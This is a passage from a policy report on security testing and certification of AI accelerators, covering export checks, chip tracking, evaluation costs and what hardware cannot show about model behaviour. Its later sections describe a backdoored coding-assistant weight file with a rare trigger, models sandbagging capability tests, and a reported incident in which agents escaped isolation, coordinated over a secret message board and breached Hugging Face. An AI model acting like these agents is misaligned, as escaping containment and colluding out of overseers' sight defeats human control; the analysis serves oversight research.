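Existing methods work best on the smallest parts of an accelerator. A laboratory can already test the encryption circuits under FIPS 140-3, add the leakage test that the scheme omits, and evaluate the root of trust under a Common Criteria profile for secure sub-systems. Firmware reviews can also begin now, and operators can match the review reports to attestations.

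Other practices need new criteria before they can be used. Attack-potential scoring would suit accelerators if it covered state attackers and had agreed rules for attacks that need a whole cluster. A protection profile could require GPUs to clear their memory between customers, isolate customers from one another and withstand a stated number of bit flips. To cover leakage of model weights, its writers would first have to choose which workloads to test and how much leakage to tolerate.

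It is unrealistic to evaluate an entire AI chip as thoroughly as a smartcard. A smartcard holds a few keys and runs small programs, while a data-centre GPU has tens of billions of transistors and runs almost any code its users write. In the few months a smartcard evaluation takes, an evaluator would have to leave most of the GPU unexamined, and a certificate for the whole GPU would greatly overstate what had been tested.

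The pace of new products is an equally serious problem. Suppose a maker releases an accelerator every year and submits each one for certification when it goes on sale. If certification takes 17 months, the certificate arrives five months after the next model, and if it takes 30, two newer models are already on sale. Either way, a buyer who required a certificate would always be training on an older model.

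Reusing evaluation results, as the smartcard industry does, could reduce the testing needed for each new AI chip. If a maker kept the same root of trust for three generations, a laboratory could evaluate it thoroughly once and then check only how each new chip connects to it. The maker could also share its design before tape-out so that the laboratory could finish part of the work before the first chips arrived. Evaluators would still have to look for new attacks on the root of trust every year, because attackers would have three generations to break it instead of one.

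## Whether deployment should depend on passing

Governments could require accelerators to pass a few narrow tests long before anyone can certify a whole chip. The United States already holds back some chips until an outside laboratory has checked them, and NVIDIA has begun to set its own conditions. These rules are meant to control exports rather than protect model weights, but they show how a release condition works.

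### Checks that already decide where chips can go

Until January 2026, the US government refused by default to license exports of chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, now reviews license applications for these chips case by case, provided that an independent laboratory checks every shipment before it leaves the country (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

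The laboratory measures the chip's computing performance, the speed of its memory and of its links to other chips, and the amount of memory in its package. It then certifies that none of these exceeds the figure in the exporter's application. It can test a sample of the chips but must choose the sample itself. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and gain nothing from the sale beyond its fee. The bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses the case-by-case review until it names another laboratory.

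These tests check whether a chip is too powerful, not whether it is secure. An H200 with a hardware Trojan or a leaking key would pass if it was no faster than the exporter had declared. The rule's security conditions concern the buyer, and the exporter has to describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening. Yet the Bureau of Industry and Security told the public in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that the tests verify the product's "performance and security".

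The bureau issued the rule five weeks after President Trump announced the change of policy. It could move fast because performance is easy to measure and the chips have to pass through the United States anyway. NVIDIA's chips come from Taiwan, and Mint reports that they go to the United States before China so that the government can collect 25% of the sale. However, the tests may not produce much experience because, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, NVIDIA has since stopped selling licensed H200s.

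The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require checks on where chips are, not tests of whether they leak information. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced chips, so that officials can tell whether anyone has diverted them to a forbidden country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. If a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, companies would have to tell the department after a reasonable time for repairs.

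Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, since the department would have two years to assess them and two more to require them. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that inspections at regular intervals give a site time to hide evidence. That objection applies equally to security tests of a cluster, because an operator who knows the date can fix the configuration the day before.

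The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland's sources said congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

Chipmakers had opposed the bill's tracking requirements as impractical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment.

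On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States will have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets them prove the identity and location of their chips to American auditors. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the software currently covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as one large cluster can contain. NVIDIA has given no start date and, as TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes, no penalty for refusing.

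TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses an open-source program on each server to read hardware data and send it to a service that NVIDIA runs. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, the system also uses attestation to confirm that the parts are genuine and correctly configured. It does not offer attestation on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200.

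NVIDIA had earlier described a way to estimate location from the delay in messages between a chip and its own servers, as TRT World reported. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives after $t$ milliseconds, the chip's distance $d$ in kilometres is at most

$$d \le \frac{200\,t}{2}$$

If a chip replies to a location check within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. The check works only if the reply must be signed with the chip's secret key and nobody has stolen that key. A smuggler who extracted the key could use an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for a GPU in China. Location checks therefore need leakage tests, which none of these rules requires.

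### Why a condition could help

A software company can often fix a bug within days, but the owner of 100,000 accelerators cannot change their circuits. No update will stop the TEE.fail attack on Intel's current processors, and no driver can fully stop GPUThor on the A6000. If such a flaw is found and fixed before manufacture, owners don't have to choose between replacing the hardware and using it with the flaw.

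Buyers cannot tell by inspection whether a chip is secure, so they have little reason to pay more for one that is, and makers have little reason to spend money on security. A trusted test result would let makers charge more for secure chips.

Only a few companies make most of the hardware in large clusters, so testing one design could protect dozens of buyers. This concentration also makes it harder for a regulator to refuse approval. Failing the leading accelerator would delay much of the industry at once, and the chip's maker would know how much pressure the regulator was under to relent. A threat to refuse approval is more credible for a new product whose predecessor is still on sale than for a chip that laboratories have already installed.

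Protections built into chips also take years to develop, and one laboratory's request may not be enough to change a chipmaker's plans. With a rule published in 2027 for chips sold from 2030, all chipmakers would know what to build while they could still change the architecture. They would also know that their competitors had to pay for the same features.

The best argument for a legal requirement is that a breach harms national security and other companies as well as the firm breached, which is why IAPS expects private firms to spend too little on security. If a stolen model would cost its developer $1 billion and everyone else $3 billion, the developer would have reason to spend as if the damage were a quarter of its true size, even if it knew exactly how secure every chip was.

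IAPS recommends a security standard and wants NIST to lead the work on it in the United States, starting with today's best practice and moving in stages towards protection against the most capable states. Companies could also use the standard to show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are.

Its other three recommendations cover problems that a test cannot solve. Governments should pay for research on side-channel defences, supply chains and the theft of model weights, partly through two new programme managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They should also arrange for AI companies to share reports of breaches and near misses, and find out which data-centre components come from China and move those supply chains elsewhere. Of the three, the research matters most for a release condition, because a regulator cannot usefully require a defence that does not yet exist.

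### Objections and replies

No one can yet set criteria for passing a whole accelerator as secure, so deployment cannot depend on a whole-chip pass for now. But laboratories can already test whether a chip rejects unsigned firmware, clears its memory between customers and avoids leaking its keys through its power consumption, and deployment could depend on passing those tests.

A narrow test brings a greater risk of false assurance, because people remember that a product passed and forget what the test covered. Even the bureau that wrote the H200 rule overstated the rule's tests in the press release announcing it. Demanding evaluations can also mislead, as those of the Infineon chip did. A certificate can state the parts tested, the assumed attacker and the date, which helps an engineer but not an investor who hears only that the chip passed. Labels should name the property tested, such as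 "key storage tested for power leakage", and never call an accelerator "secure". Some false assurance will remain, and a regulator should count it as a drawback of the scheme.

Makers worry about handing over their designs. An examiner that holds the plans of several leading accelerators becomes a target for the same spies the tests are meant to stop. But many useful tests need only the finished chip, and for the others the examiner can work on the maker's premises and take away only the results. Reviewers under the S.A.F.E. programme already read confidential firmware. The objection is stronger for complete circuit designs, partly because if the US government demanded NVIDIA's RTL code as a condition of sale, other governments, including China's, could do the same.

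Fixed costs favour big companies. If an evaluation cost $10 million, a maker that sold a million accelerators would pay $10 for each, while a newcomer that sold 10,000 would pay $1,000, about 3% of a $30,000 price. A government could cover part of the newcomer's fee, and a shared root of trust such as Caliptra would leave less to evaluate. Delays are harder to subsidise. A large maker can keep selling its older products during a long review, but a newcomer with a single chip may run out of money. Any scheme should therefore set a deadline for the examiner as well as for the maker.

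The most serious objection is that thieves have cheaper routes. A sensible attacker takes the cheapest one, so the cost of stealing a model is

$$C = \min(c_{\text{software}},\; c_{\text{staff}},\; c_{\text{hardware}})$$

If bribing an employee costs $1 million, an attacker would choose the bribe whether a hardware attack costs $10 million or $100 million. Laboratories still working towards SL3 should probably spend any additional money on software and personnel security.

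This is a good reason not to require side-channel defences for every accelerator today. It is a weaker argument against testing isolation, memory clearing and firmware, because flaws there can be exploited through software, as LeftoverLocals and GPUBreach showed. Lead times also matter, because if a laboratory expects to close the easier routes by 2030, the chips it will need then must be in design well before that date.

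### What a delay costs

If 100,000 accelerators stand idle for a week, 16.8 million accelerator-hours are lost. At an assumed rental price of $2 per accelerator-hour, that computing time is worth about $34 million.

Prices were higher in 2026. The August market rates are from the data firm Silicon Data, as reported by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). The other prices are what the neocloud Nebius has charged since 1 October for accelerators rented on demand, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

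| Accelerator and price | Per hour | 100,000 idle for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate | $2 | $34 million |
| H100, market rate | Almost $3 | About $50 million |
| H100, Nebius | $4.50 | $76 million |
| B200, market rate | $5.50 to $5.80 | $92 million to $97 million |
| B200, Nebius | $8.50 | $143 million |

About $95 million is a reasonable central estimate for a new cluster, since nobody rents 100,000 accelerators at the on-demand price, but it could be off by a factor of two. Silicon Data's B200 rate rose by less than a fifth between January and August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that by October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using different data, put the rise since January at 120%. S&P Global Energy says prices also vary with the provider and the contract.

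An accountant might reach a much lower number by counting only depreciation. An accelerator that costs $30,000 and lasts six years loses about $96 of its value each week, so all 100,000 lose about $9.6 million. This figure understates the loss when computing power is scarce, because the owner could have rented the machines out for far more.

The timing of the tests matters more than the exact price. If ten companies each build a cluster of 100,000 accelerators of the same design and leave it idle for a week of tests, they lose about $950 million in total. If a laboratory instead tests 100 early samples for ten weeks, while the maker is still preparing the chip for sale, the computing time costs about $1 million. Staff and instruments would add to this, but hardly enough to make up the difference.

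Early testing loses its advantage if it delays the launch. A one-week delay would hold up all ten clusters, so the loss could again approach $950 million, although the buyers would not yet have paid for the chips. Leaving one cluster idle for 17 months, the shortest estimate of how long the H100's certification took, would cost about $7 billion. Rather than accept that, companies would buy older chips or build in a country without the rule.

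Some late testing is still necessary, because tampering and installation mistakes happen after the design test, but it does not have to stop the whole cluster. Testing 300 accelerators for a week costs about $285,000 in lost time, and running automatic checks on all 100,000 for an hour costs about $565,000. Together that is less than 1% of the cost of shutting down the whole cluster for a week.

Whether these measures are worth paying for depends on how much they reduce the chance of theft. If losing a model would cost $1 billion, a $95 million shutdown has to cut that chance by at least 9.5 percentage points to be worthwhile, while the $850,000 combination has to cut it by at least 0.085 points. Nobody has measured the reduction for either, partly because companies rarely have to report breaches. IAPS cites OpenAI, which did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because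 it judged that the attacker was acting alone. IAPS's proposal to share incident reports would give regulators some of the missing data.

### Why one country's certificate may not persuade another

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip the company was selling to Chinese customers, and to hand over supporting documents. The regulator's statement, quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), cited no test results. It referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and to unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA could already track chips and shut them down remotely.

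NVIDIA replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company was in an awkward position because the ability to locate a chip reassures the US government but alarms the Chinese government. NVIDIA publishes the code of the Fleet Intelligence program that runs on the server, but this addresses only part of the concern because the chip's firmware and circuits remain secret.

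A certificate from an American laboratory would not have helped much, because Beijing could suspect that a laboratory Washington can disqualify at will would not report a backdoor Washington wanted. American buyers would have the same doubts about a Chinese laboratory's certificate for a Chinese accelerator. No laboratory's tests can rule out a backdoor that activates only on a rare trigger.

If the other side's experts do the testing, they could find a flaw in a chip and keep it secret for their own government to use. Allies can manage this risk more easily. Around thirty countries recognise one another's Common Criteria security certificates, though mostly at the lower levels of assurance, and China is not among them. It is therefore plausible that the United States, Europe and Japan could share a testing condition. One that China and the United States both trust would probably require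 each side to test chips it had picked at random.

Beijing's later restrictions on the H200 do not show how much a better certificate could achieve, because their motive is unclear. In January 2026, Chinese officials limited imports of the chip to special cases, just as Washington was allowing its sale. Observers quoted in BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) suggested security concerns, support for domestic chipmakers and bargaining over trade as possible motives. If the aim was to help Chinese chipmakers, no test result would have changed the decision.

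### Forms the condition could take

A release condition need not be a law. The main options differ in whom they bind and how much pressure they put on the chipmaker.

| Form | Who enforces it | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A regulator | Binds all competitors equally | Needs agreed criteria and is slow to change |
| Government procurement | The agency that buys | Can start with one large order | Private laboratories can go on buying untested chips |
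| Contract between laboratory and vendor | The laboratory | Can fit one laboratory's needs | Fails if the vendor has plenty of other customers |
| Published results without a pass mark | Buyers and insurers | Needs no agreement on how much leakage is too much | Buyers may ignore poor results |
| Gate for the most sensitive workloads | The operator or a regulator | Leaves ordinary work undisturbed | Comes too late to change the silicon |

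Governments have long used procurement rules to require security testing. US federal agencies must use FIPS-validated modules when they encrypt sensitive data, which is a major reason manufacturers accept the wait for validation. The effect of a similar rule on AI hardware would depend on how much of it governments buy. An agency that rents time on a commercial cluster could extend the rule to rented hardware by requiring the cloud company to use tested machines.

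Contracts work well only for the side with more bargaining power. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, and partners get preferred access to scarce chips. The SL5 draft instead relies on laboratories to set conditions for chipmakers, but a laboratory waiting for accelerators has little bargaining power. Several laboratories could ask for the same features together, although competition authorities might want to review this.

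Publishing test results without setting a pass mark avoids the hardest statistical question, which is how many traces a chip must withstand. A report could state how many traces the best attack needed to recover a key and let each buyer decide whether that was enough. A hospital might accept a chip whose key takes ten million traces to extract, while a laboratory that expects foreign spies might reject it. Attackers could also use the figures to choose which accelerator to target, so the examiner should publish the result but keep the probe's position and the attack code confidential.

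The best first step is to require machines to pass security tests before they run sensitive workloads. This requirement would apply only to the few clusters that hold the most valuable unreleased models, and machines that failed the tests could still do other work. The operator would have to define "sensitive" in advance, perhaps by the cost of training the model, because a team with a deadline will be tempted to call its run ordinary. But the requirement would give chipmakers little reason to change their designs. Procurement rules announced several years ahead could give them one, and a law could follow once different laboratories got the same results from the same chip.

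### Who tests, who waives and what a failure triggers

An examiner must be independent of the company whose chip it tests. The H200 rule bars a laboratory from holding a stake in the sale, but the exporter still picks and pays the laboratory, so a lenient laboratory may win more business. A regulator could remove this incentive to be lenient by assigning laboratories from an approved list and paying them from a fund that all makers pay into. A cluster's operator can run the automatic checks itself if an outsider draws the sample and repeats some of the checks.

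Testing defenses against SL5 attackers would require people with similar skills, many of whom work for intelligence agencies. These agencies have a conflict of interest, since a flaw in an accelerator that other countries also use is valuable to them while it stays secret. A government that involved them would need to require them to report any flaw they found during a release test to the maker.

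The first time a flagship chip fails, somebody will ask for a waiver. If the rule has no procedure for granting one, the regulator may quietly lower the standard instead. The person who grants waivers should not be responsible for the training schedule or for chip sales. In a company, this could be the head of security, who would report each waiver to the board. In government, it should be an official outside any department that promotes the industry. Each waiver should name the machines, the flaw, the extra protection in place and an end date. The regulator should publish the number of waivers, because a steady rise would suggest either that the pass mark is unrealistic or that nobody takes it seriously.

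What follows a failure should depend on the fault:

- **The chip accepts unsigned firmware.** The maker fixes the start-up code, if it can still be changed, and the laboratory repeats the test before sales begin.
- **The chip's power use reveals its keys.** The regulator approves the chip for work at SL3 at most.
- **One server has been tampered with.** The operator isolates it and inspects the rest of that shipment while the other machines keep working.
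- **A previously approved design turns out to be insecure.** The regulator withdraws approval for the uses that the flaw affects.

When a chip fails, the regulator also has to decide whom to tell. Announcing the flaw at once would reveal to attackers a weakness in chips that may already be in use elsewhere, but if the regulator stays silent, other buyers will keep ordering them. It could warn existing owners in confidence on the first day, suspend new approvals without giving details, and publish the flaw after 90 days or when a fix is ready, whichever comes first. If no fix is possible, the maker would have those 90 days to help its customers move their most sensitive work to other machines.

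## What hardware checks cannot show about AI behaviour

An accelerator can pass every test described so far and still run a harmful model, because its job is to carry out whatever calculation it receives. Let $W$ stand for a model's weights, $x$ for an input, and $f_W(x)$ for the output that the model's mathematics prescribes. Apart from small rounding differences, a sound chip satisfies

$$\text{for every } W \text{ and } x: \quad \text{chip}(W, x) = f_W(x)$$

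A proof that hardware computes correctly applies equally to all weight files, so it cannot show that one is safer than another. A model with a particular weight file $W$ is safe if its output $f_W(x)$ is acceptable for every input $x$ it will meet. An examiner could prove completely that the hardware is correct and still know nothing about whether the model is safe.

The chip's security features do not show how a model will behave. Encryption protects weights from theft whether or not they are harmful. Signature checks cover the program that multiplies the matrices but not the weights, which reach the chip as data. Noninterference keeps one customer's secrets from affecting what another customer sees, but a model that holds a secret can still reveal it in an ordinary reply to its own user.

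Hardware can limit what any model is able to do, for example by cutting off its network connection, but it cannot show what a model will do within those limits.

### Two weight files on one chip

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant and saves it as file A. An employee secretly trains a copy further, on examples that teach it to leave out a password check in some of the programs it writes, and saves it as file B. Each file holds seven billion 16-bit weights and takes up 14 gigabytes. If the prompts are the same length and the replies are the same length, the GPU performs the same operations in the same order for both files, but on different numbers.

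An H100 would produce a valid attestation with identical measurements whether it ran A or the sabotaged B, because its report covers firmware and settings rather than weights. The software that loads the model can add a fingerprint of the weight file, which would differ between A and B. But changing even one bit of the file produces an entirely different fingerprint, so comparing fingerprints cannot distinguish a harmless correction to A from the sabotage in B.

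The fingerprint becomes useful once someone has tested file A and published its fingerprint with the results. An operator can then prove to customers that the cluster is running the tested file, and an employee who later swaps in file B will be caught. But if the employee sabotages the model before the tests, the testers receive file B, and the sabotage will be caught only if they find the flaw.

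Behavioural tests may miss the flaw. Suppose B leaves out the check only when a prompt mentions one particular company, which happens in one prompt in ten million. A tester who tries 100,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing the flaw. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot rule out hidden objectives, however well testers carry them out. It adds that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is not yet mature enough to do so. A hardware certificate cannot rule out hidden objectives either.

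Even an honest approval of file A covers only the conditions of the test. The same weights can be harmless in a chat window and dangerous when the model has an administrator's password, but their fingerprint is the same in both cases. An approval therefore needs to list the tools and permissions the model had during testing, and the operator needs to check those separately.

### The Hugging Face incident

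In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills internally, with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure.

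The published explanations concern the agents' behaviour and the failure to contain them, not a faulty accelerator. OpenAI concluded that alignment, the effort to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. Their analysis focuses on how the agents used a secret message board to work together, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

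OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out a plan of action with sections on network access, confined execution, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, changes to training, and incident response. Certified accelerators would not have prevented the incident, because they would have carried out the agents' calculations just as accurately as uncertified ones.

Testing every exit from the assembled cluster might have found one of the agents' routes in advance, but a capable agent may think of routes that the examiners did not.

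In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues class a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a form of insider threat. They say this revision contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, but that defences against foreign states overlap substantially with the measures needed.

The draft's limit on outgoing data would slow a model trying to copy itself as much as it would slow a spy. Protections against spies help much less against sabotage by a model. At one megabyte per second, a two-kilobyte malicious command gets out in two milliseconds, and a model that writes its company's software can put the sabotage into its ordinary work.

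### Receipts and restricted deployment

Hardware can provide trustworthy evidence of what ran, even if it cannot be used to assess what ran. The most ambitious proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), would put each accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving would pass through this processor. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys.

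The guarantee processor would sign receipts that record which data the accelerator processed and how. Several processors could combine their receipts into one that reveals less than the originals. If three devices contributed 2 × 10²⁴, 3 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴ operations to training a model, the combined receipt could show only that training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

Receipts could also contain fingerprints of the training data, or show that a safety filter was running alongside a model. An operator who accounted for a data centre's entire capacity could prove that there was no room left for a large undeclared training run.

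The same processor could enforce rules, such as releasing a model only to approved devices or stopping a training run when the model exceeds a score on a test of dangerous abilities. In the example of the two weight files, a cluster could block everything except file A from starting.

Signed receipts would also be useful after an incident. An agent with administrator rights can rewrite an ordinary log but cannot forge a receipt without the guarantee processor's key. It could still delete receipts, so the processor would have to number them and send copies to a separate machine, where investigators would notice a gap in the numbering.

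Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the chip cannot determine whether someone using a model to search for vulnerabilities in a computer system intends to repair or exploit them. They also note that many safety properties cannot yet be defined precisely enough for a device to check automatically.

Testing a model inside the enclosure could prove that the right test ran on the right weights and that nobody altered the score. But the score could still be misleading, because a developer could train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues call guarding against this a very difficult open problem. They also expect the enclosures and verification software to take several years to develop.

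### What power draw and telemetry reveal

A regulator who cannot put a new processor beside every chip may still be able to monitor the chips from outside. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether telemetry (routine readings such as temperature and memory use) or a current sensor can reveal secret training.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier that uses nine readings NVIDIA GPUs report, taken once a second. They trained it on 1,404 runs across nine GPU models, and it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to detect them. It detected 43% to 87% of training under the hardest disguises it had not seen before.

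The classifier raised false alarms on about 3% of its readings of permitted work. On 10,000 GPUs running only permitted work, that would be around 300 false alarms in every round of checks. A more basic weakness is that the readings pass through software the operator controls, so the operator could forge them. The method therefore needs tamper-resistant hardware to protect the readings.

A sensor clamped around the power cable measures current without relying on the operator's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used one on an H200 GPU. Each training step ends with an update to the model's weights, and the current briefly dips because the update mostly moves data instead of calculating. A classifier using the sensor's readings distinguished between training, answering requests and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models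 it had not seen.

Their disguise that was hardest to detect hid small updates to a LoRA, a set of thin add-on matrices, among many ordinary requests. The classifier detected this training 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time once they added a rule for detecting the dip. Disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the full model.

The detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) learned the current GPUs draw during the operator's declared work, rather than what training looks like, and flagged everything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

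The detector's reliability depends on its recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 recordings of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training, and nothing indicated the failure. An operator could cause this by training a model while inspectors were making the recordings. An alarm also doesn't prove that a model was trained, because the detector flagged a run that discarded every update and so never changed the model.

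These three experiments ask what kind of work a GPU is doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ask how much hidden work a power reading could conceal. The energy for one operation varies with the numbers, the format and the voltage, and the operator controls all of these. A cheater can do the declared work cheaply and spend the energy saved on something else. Leaving out changes in cooling and idle power, the hidden share of the machine's capacity is at most

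$$\beta = h\,\frac{r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}}$$

Here $h$ is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the lowest energy per hidden operation. If the declared work uses half of capacity at 1.0 to 1.4 units of energy per operation, and each hidden operation uses 0.5 units, the cheater can hide work equal to 40% of capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the time left over.

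On A100 GPUs, the worst-case bound on hidden work was 1.16. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the bound to 0.059 under the strictest conditions, which include letting the inspector rerun the declared work. Power readings alone are therefore weak evidence of how much work is hidden, but they become much stronger if the operator has to cooperate.

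In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried to monitor a GPU without trusting either its host or its firmware. They stored a 60-gigabyte block of random data in an H100's memory and sent puzzles that required it. If the operator had moved the block elsewhere to make room for a large model, the answer arrived over 350 milliseconds late. They did not report how often this test raised false alarms or missed cases.

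| Experiment | What it could distinguish | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Training from other work, on nine GPU models | Genuine readings from forged ones |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Training, answering requests and non-AI work, on one GPU | Some disguised training from answering requests, without the extra rule |
| Kimpson | Declared from undeclared work, on one GPU | Undeclared training from undeclared non-AI work |
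| Kimpson and colleagues | Possible from impossible amounts of hidden work | Cheap from expensive operations |
| Monfared and colleagues | Data in the GPU's own memory from data held elsewhere | One program from another with similar demands |

None of these methods could distinguish training on file A from training on file B, because the difference is in the examples. Rahman and Tajdari describe it as an advantage that their telemetry does not record weights or training data, since companies want to keep both private. Without that information, however, the telemetry cannot show what a model has learned.

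Power monitoring probably conflicts only slightly with the leakage tests, which favour chips that reveal less. Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the useful signal from AI work lies below about 20 kilohertz, far slower than the changes in single bits that reveal keys. An inspector could therefore recognise training from a chip's power use even if the chip did not leak its keys.

### When hardware changes a model's behaviour

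Behavioural tests depend on the hardware in turn. A tester sees what the chip produces and has to assume it matches $f_W(x)$. Bit flips like GPUHammer's can make this assumption false. A fingerprint of the weight file on disk would still match after such an attack, because the flip changes only the copy in the GPU's memory.

Silent data corruption can mislead a tester too. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s, and attributes six to silent data corruption. That is one every nine days, or roughly one for every 400 years of work by a single GPU. Google's first Gemini technical report (2023) similarly estimates one every week or two. Neither figure includes errors that nobody noticed.

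At Meta's error rate, a behavioural test that takes ten hours on eight GPUs has about a 1 in 44,000 chance of an error. But this average is misleading because a defective chip can repeat the same error, and a tester who uses one could completely misjudge a model. Repeating part of the test on a second machine helps guard against this and takes little extra computing time.

Chips with no faults can also give different results for the same calculation, because computers round numbers. One common 16-bit format cannot represent any number between 2,048 and 2,050, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again, and so does adding another 1. If the chip adds the two 1s first, the total is 2,050. GPU models add numbers in different orders, and Monfared and colleagues describe how the resulting rounding errors can identify a GPU's model, though not the individual chip.

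Such differences matter because a language model writes one token at a time. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models on different types and numbers of GPUs and with different batch sizes. They always took the most likely token, so the answers should have been identical. One reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens.

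Rounding differences are unlikely to make a helpful model sabotage its tasks, since they shift individual answers slightly and in no consistent direction. But a model that barely passes a safety test on the tester's GPUs might fail it on the operator's. Testers should therefore use the same GPU model, number format and batch size as the operator, or require a score well above the pass mark.

### Could proofs cover behaviour too?

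Some researchers hope to extend mathematical proof from the chip to the AI system running on it. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls for AI that provably meets written requirements, and argues that only this approach can guarantee control of very capable systems. Software would come with a proof that it meets the requirements, and hardware could block any software without one.

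Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it takes enormous effort. People could therefore let an AI they do not trust write both the program and its proof, and rely only on a small checker. Large neural networks are currently too opaque for this, so Tegmark and Omohundro suggest using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task of guaranteeing that an AI is safe into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification as long as the world model is right.

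This approach could work well for the sabotaged coding assistant. The world model would describe the programming language and the server, and the specification would require the right password for every login. If every program had to come with a proof that it met this requirement, the checker would reject the flawed programs from file B, and nobody would need to know what B had learned. The checker would still not catch flaws that the specification does not cover.

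In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that a proof deals with symbols and applies to the physical world only through a model of that world. He argues that no good enough model exists for the dangers that worry people most. Proving that a new DNA sequence could never harm anyone, for example, would require a detailed model of the human body and precise data about the bodies in question. Dickson does not expect AI to supply the model or the data soon.

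The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues allows a world model to include uncertainty, so a proof could show that the probability of harm is below some limit without ruling it out. Engineers likewise approve bridges using approximate models with safety margins. But an AI that searches widely for ways to reach a goal may find exactly the actions for which the world model is wrong, a risk that bridges do not pose.

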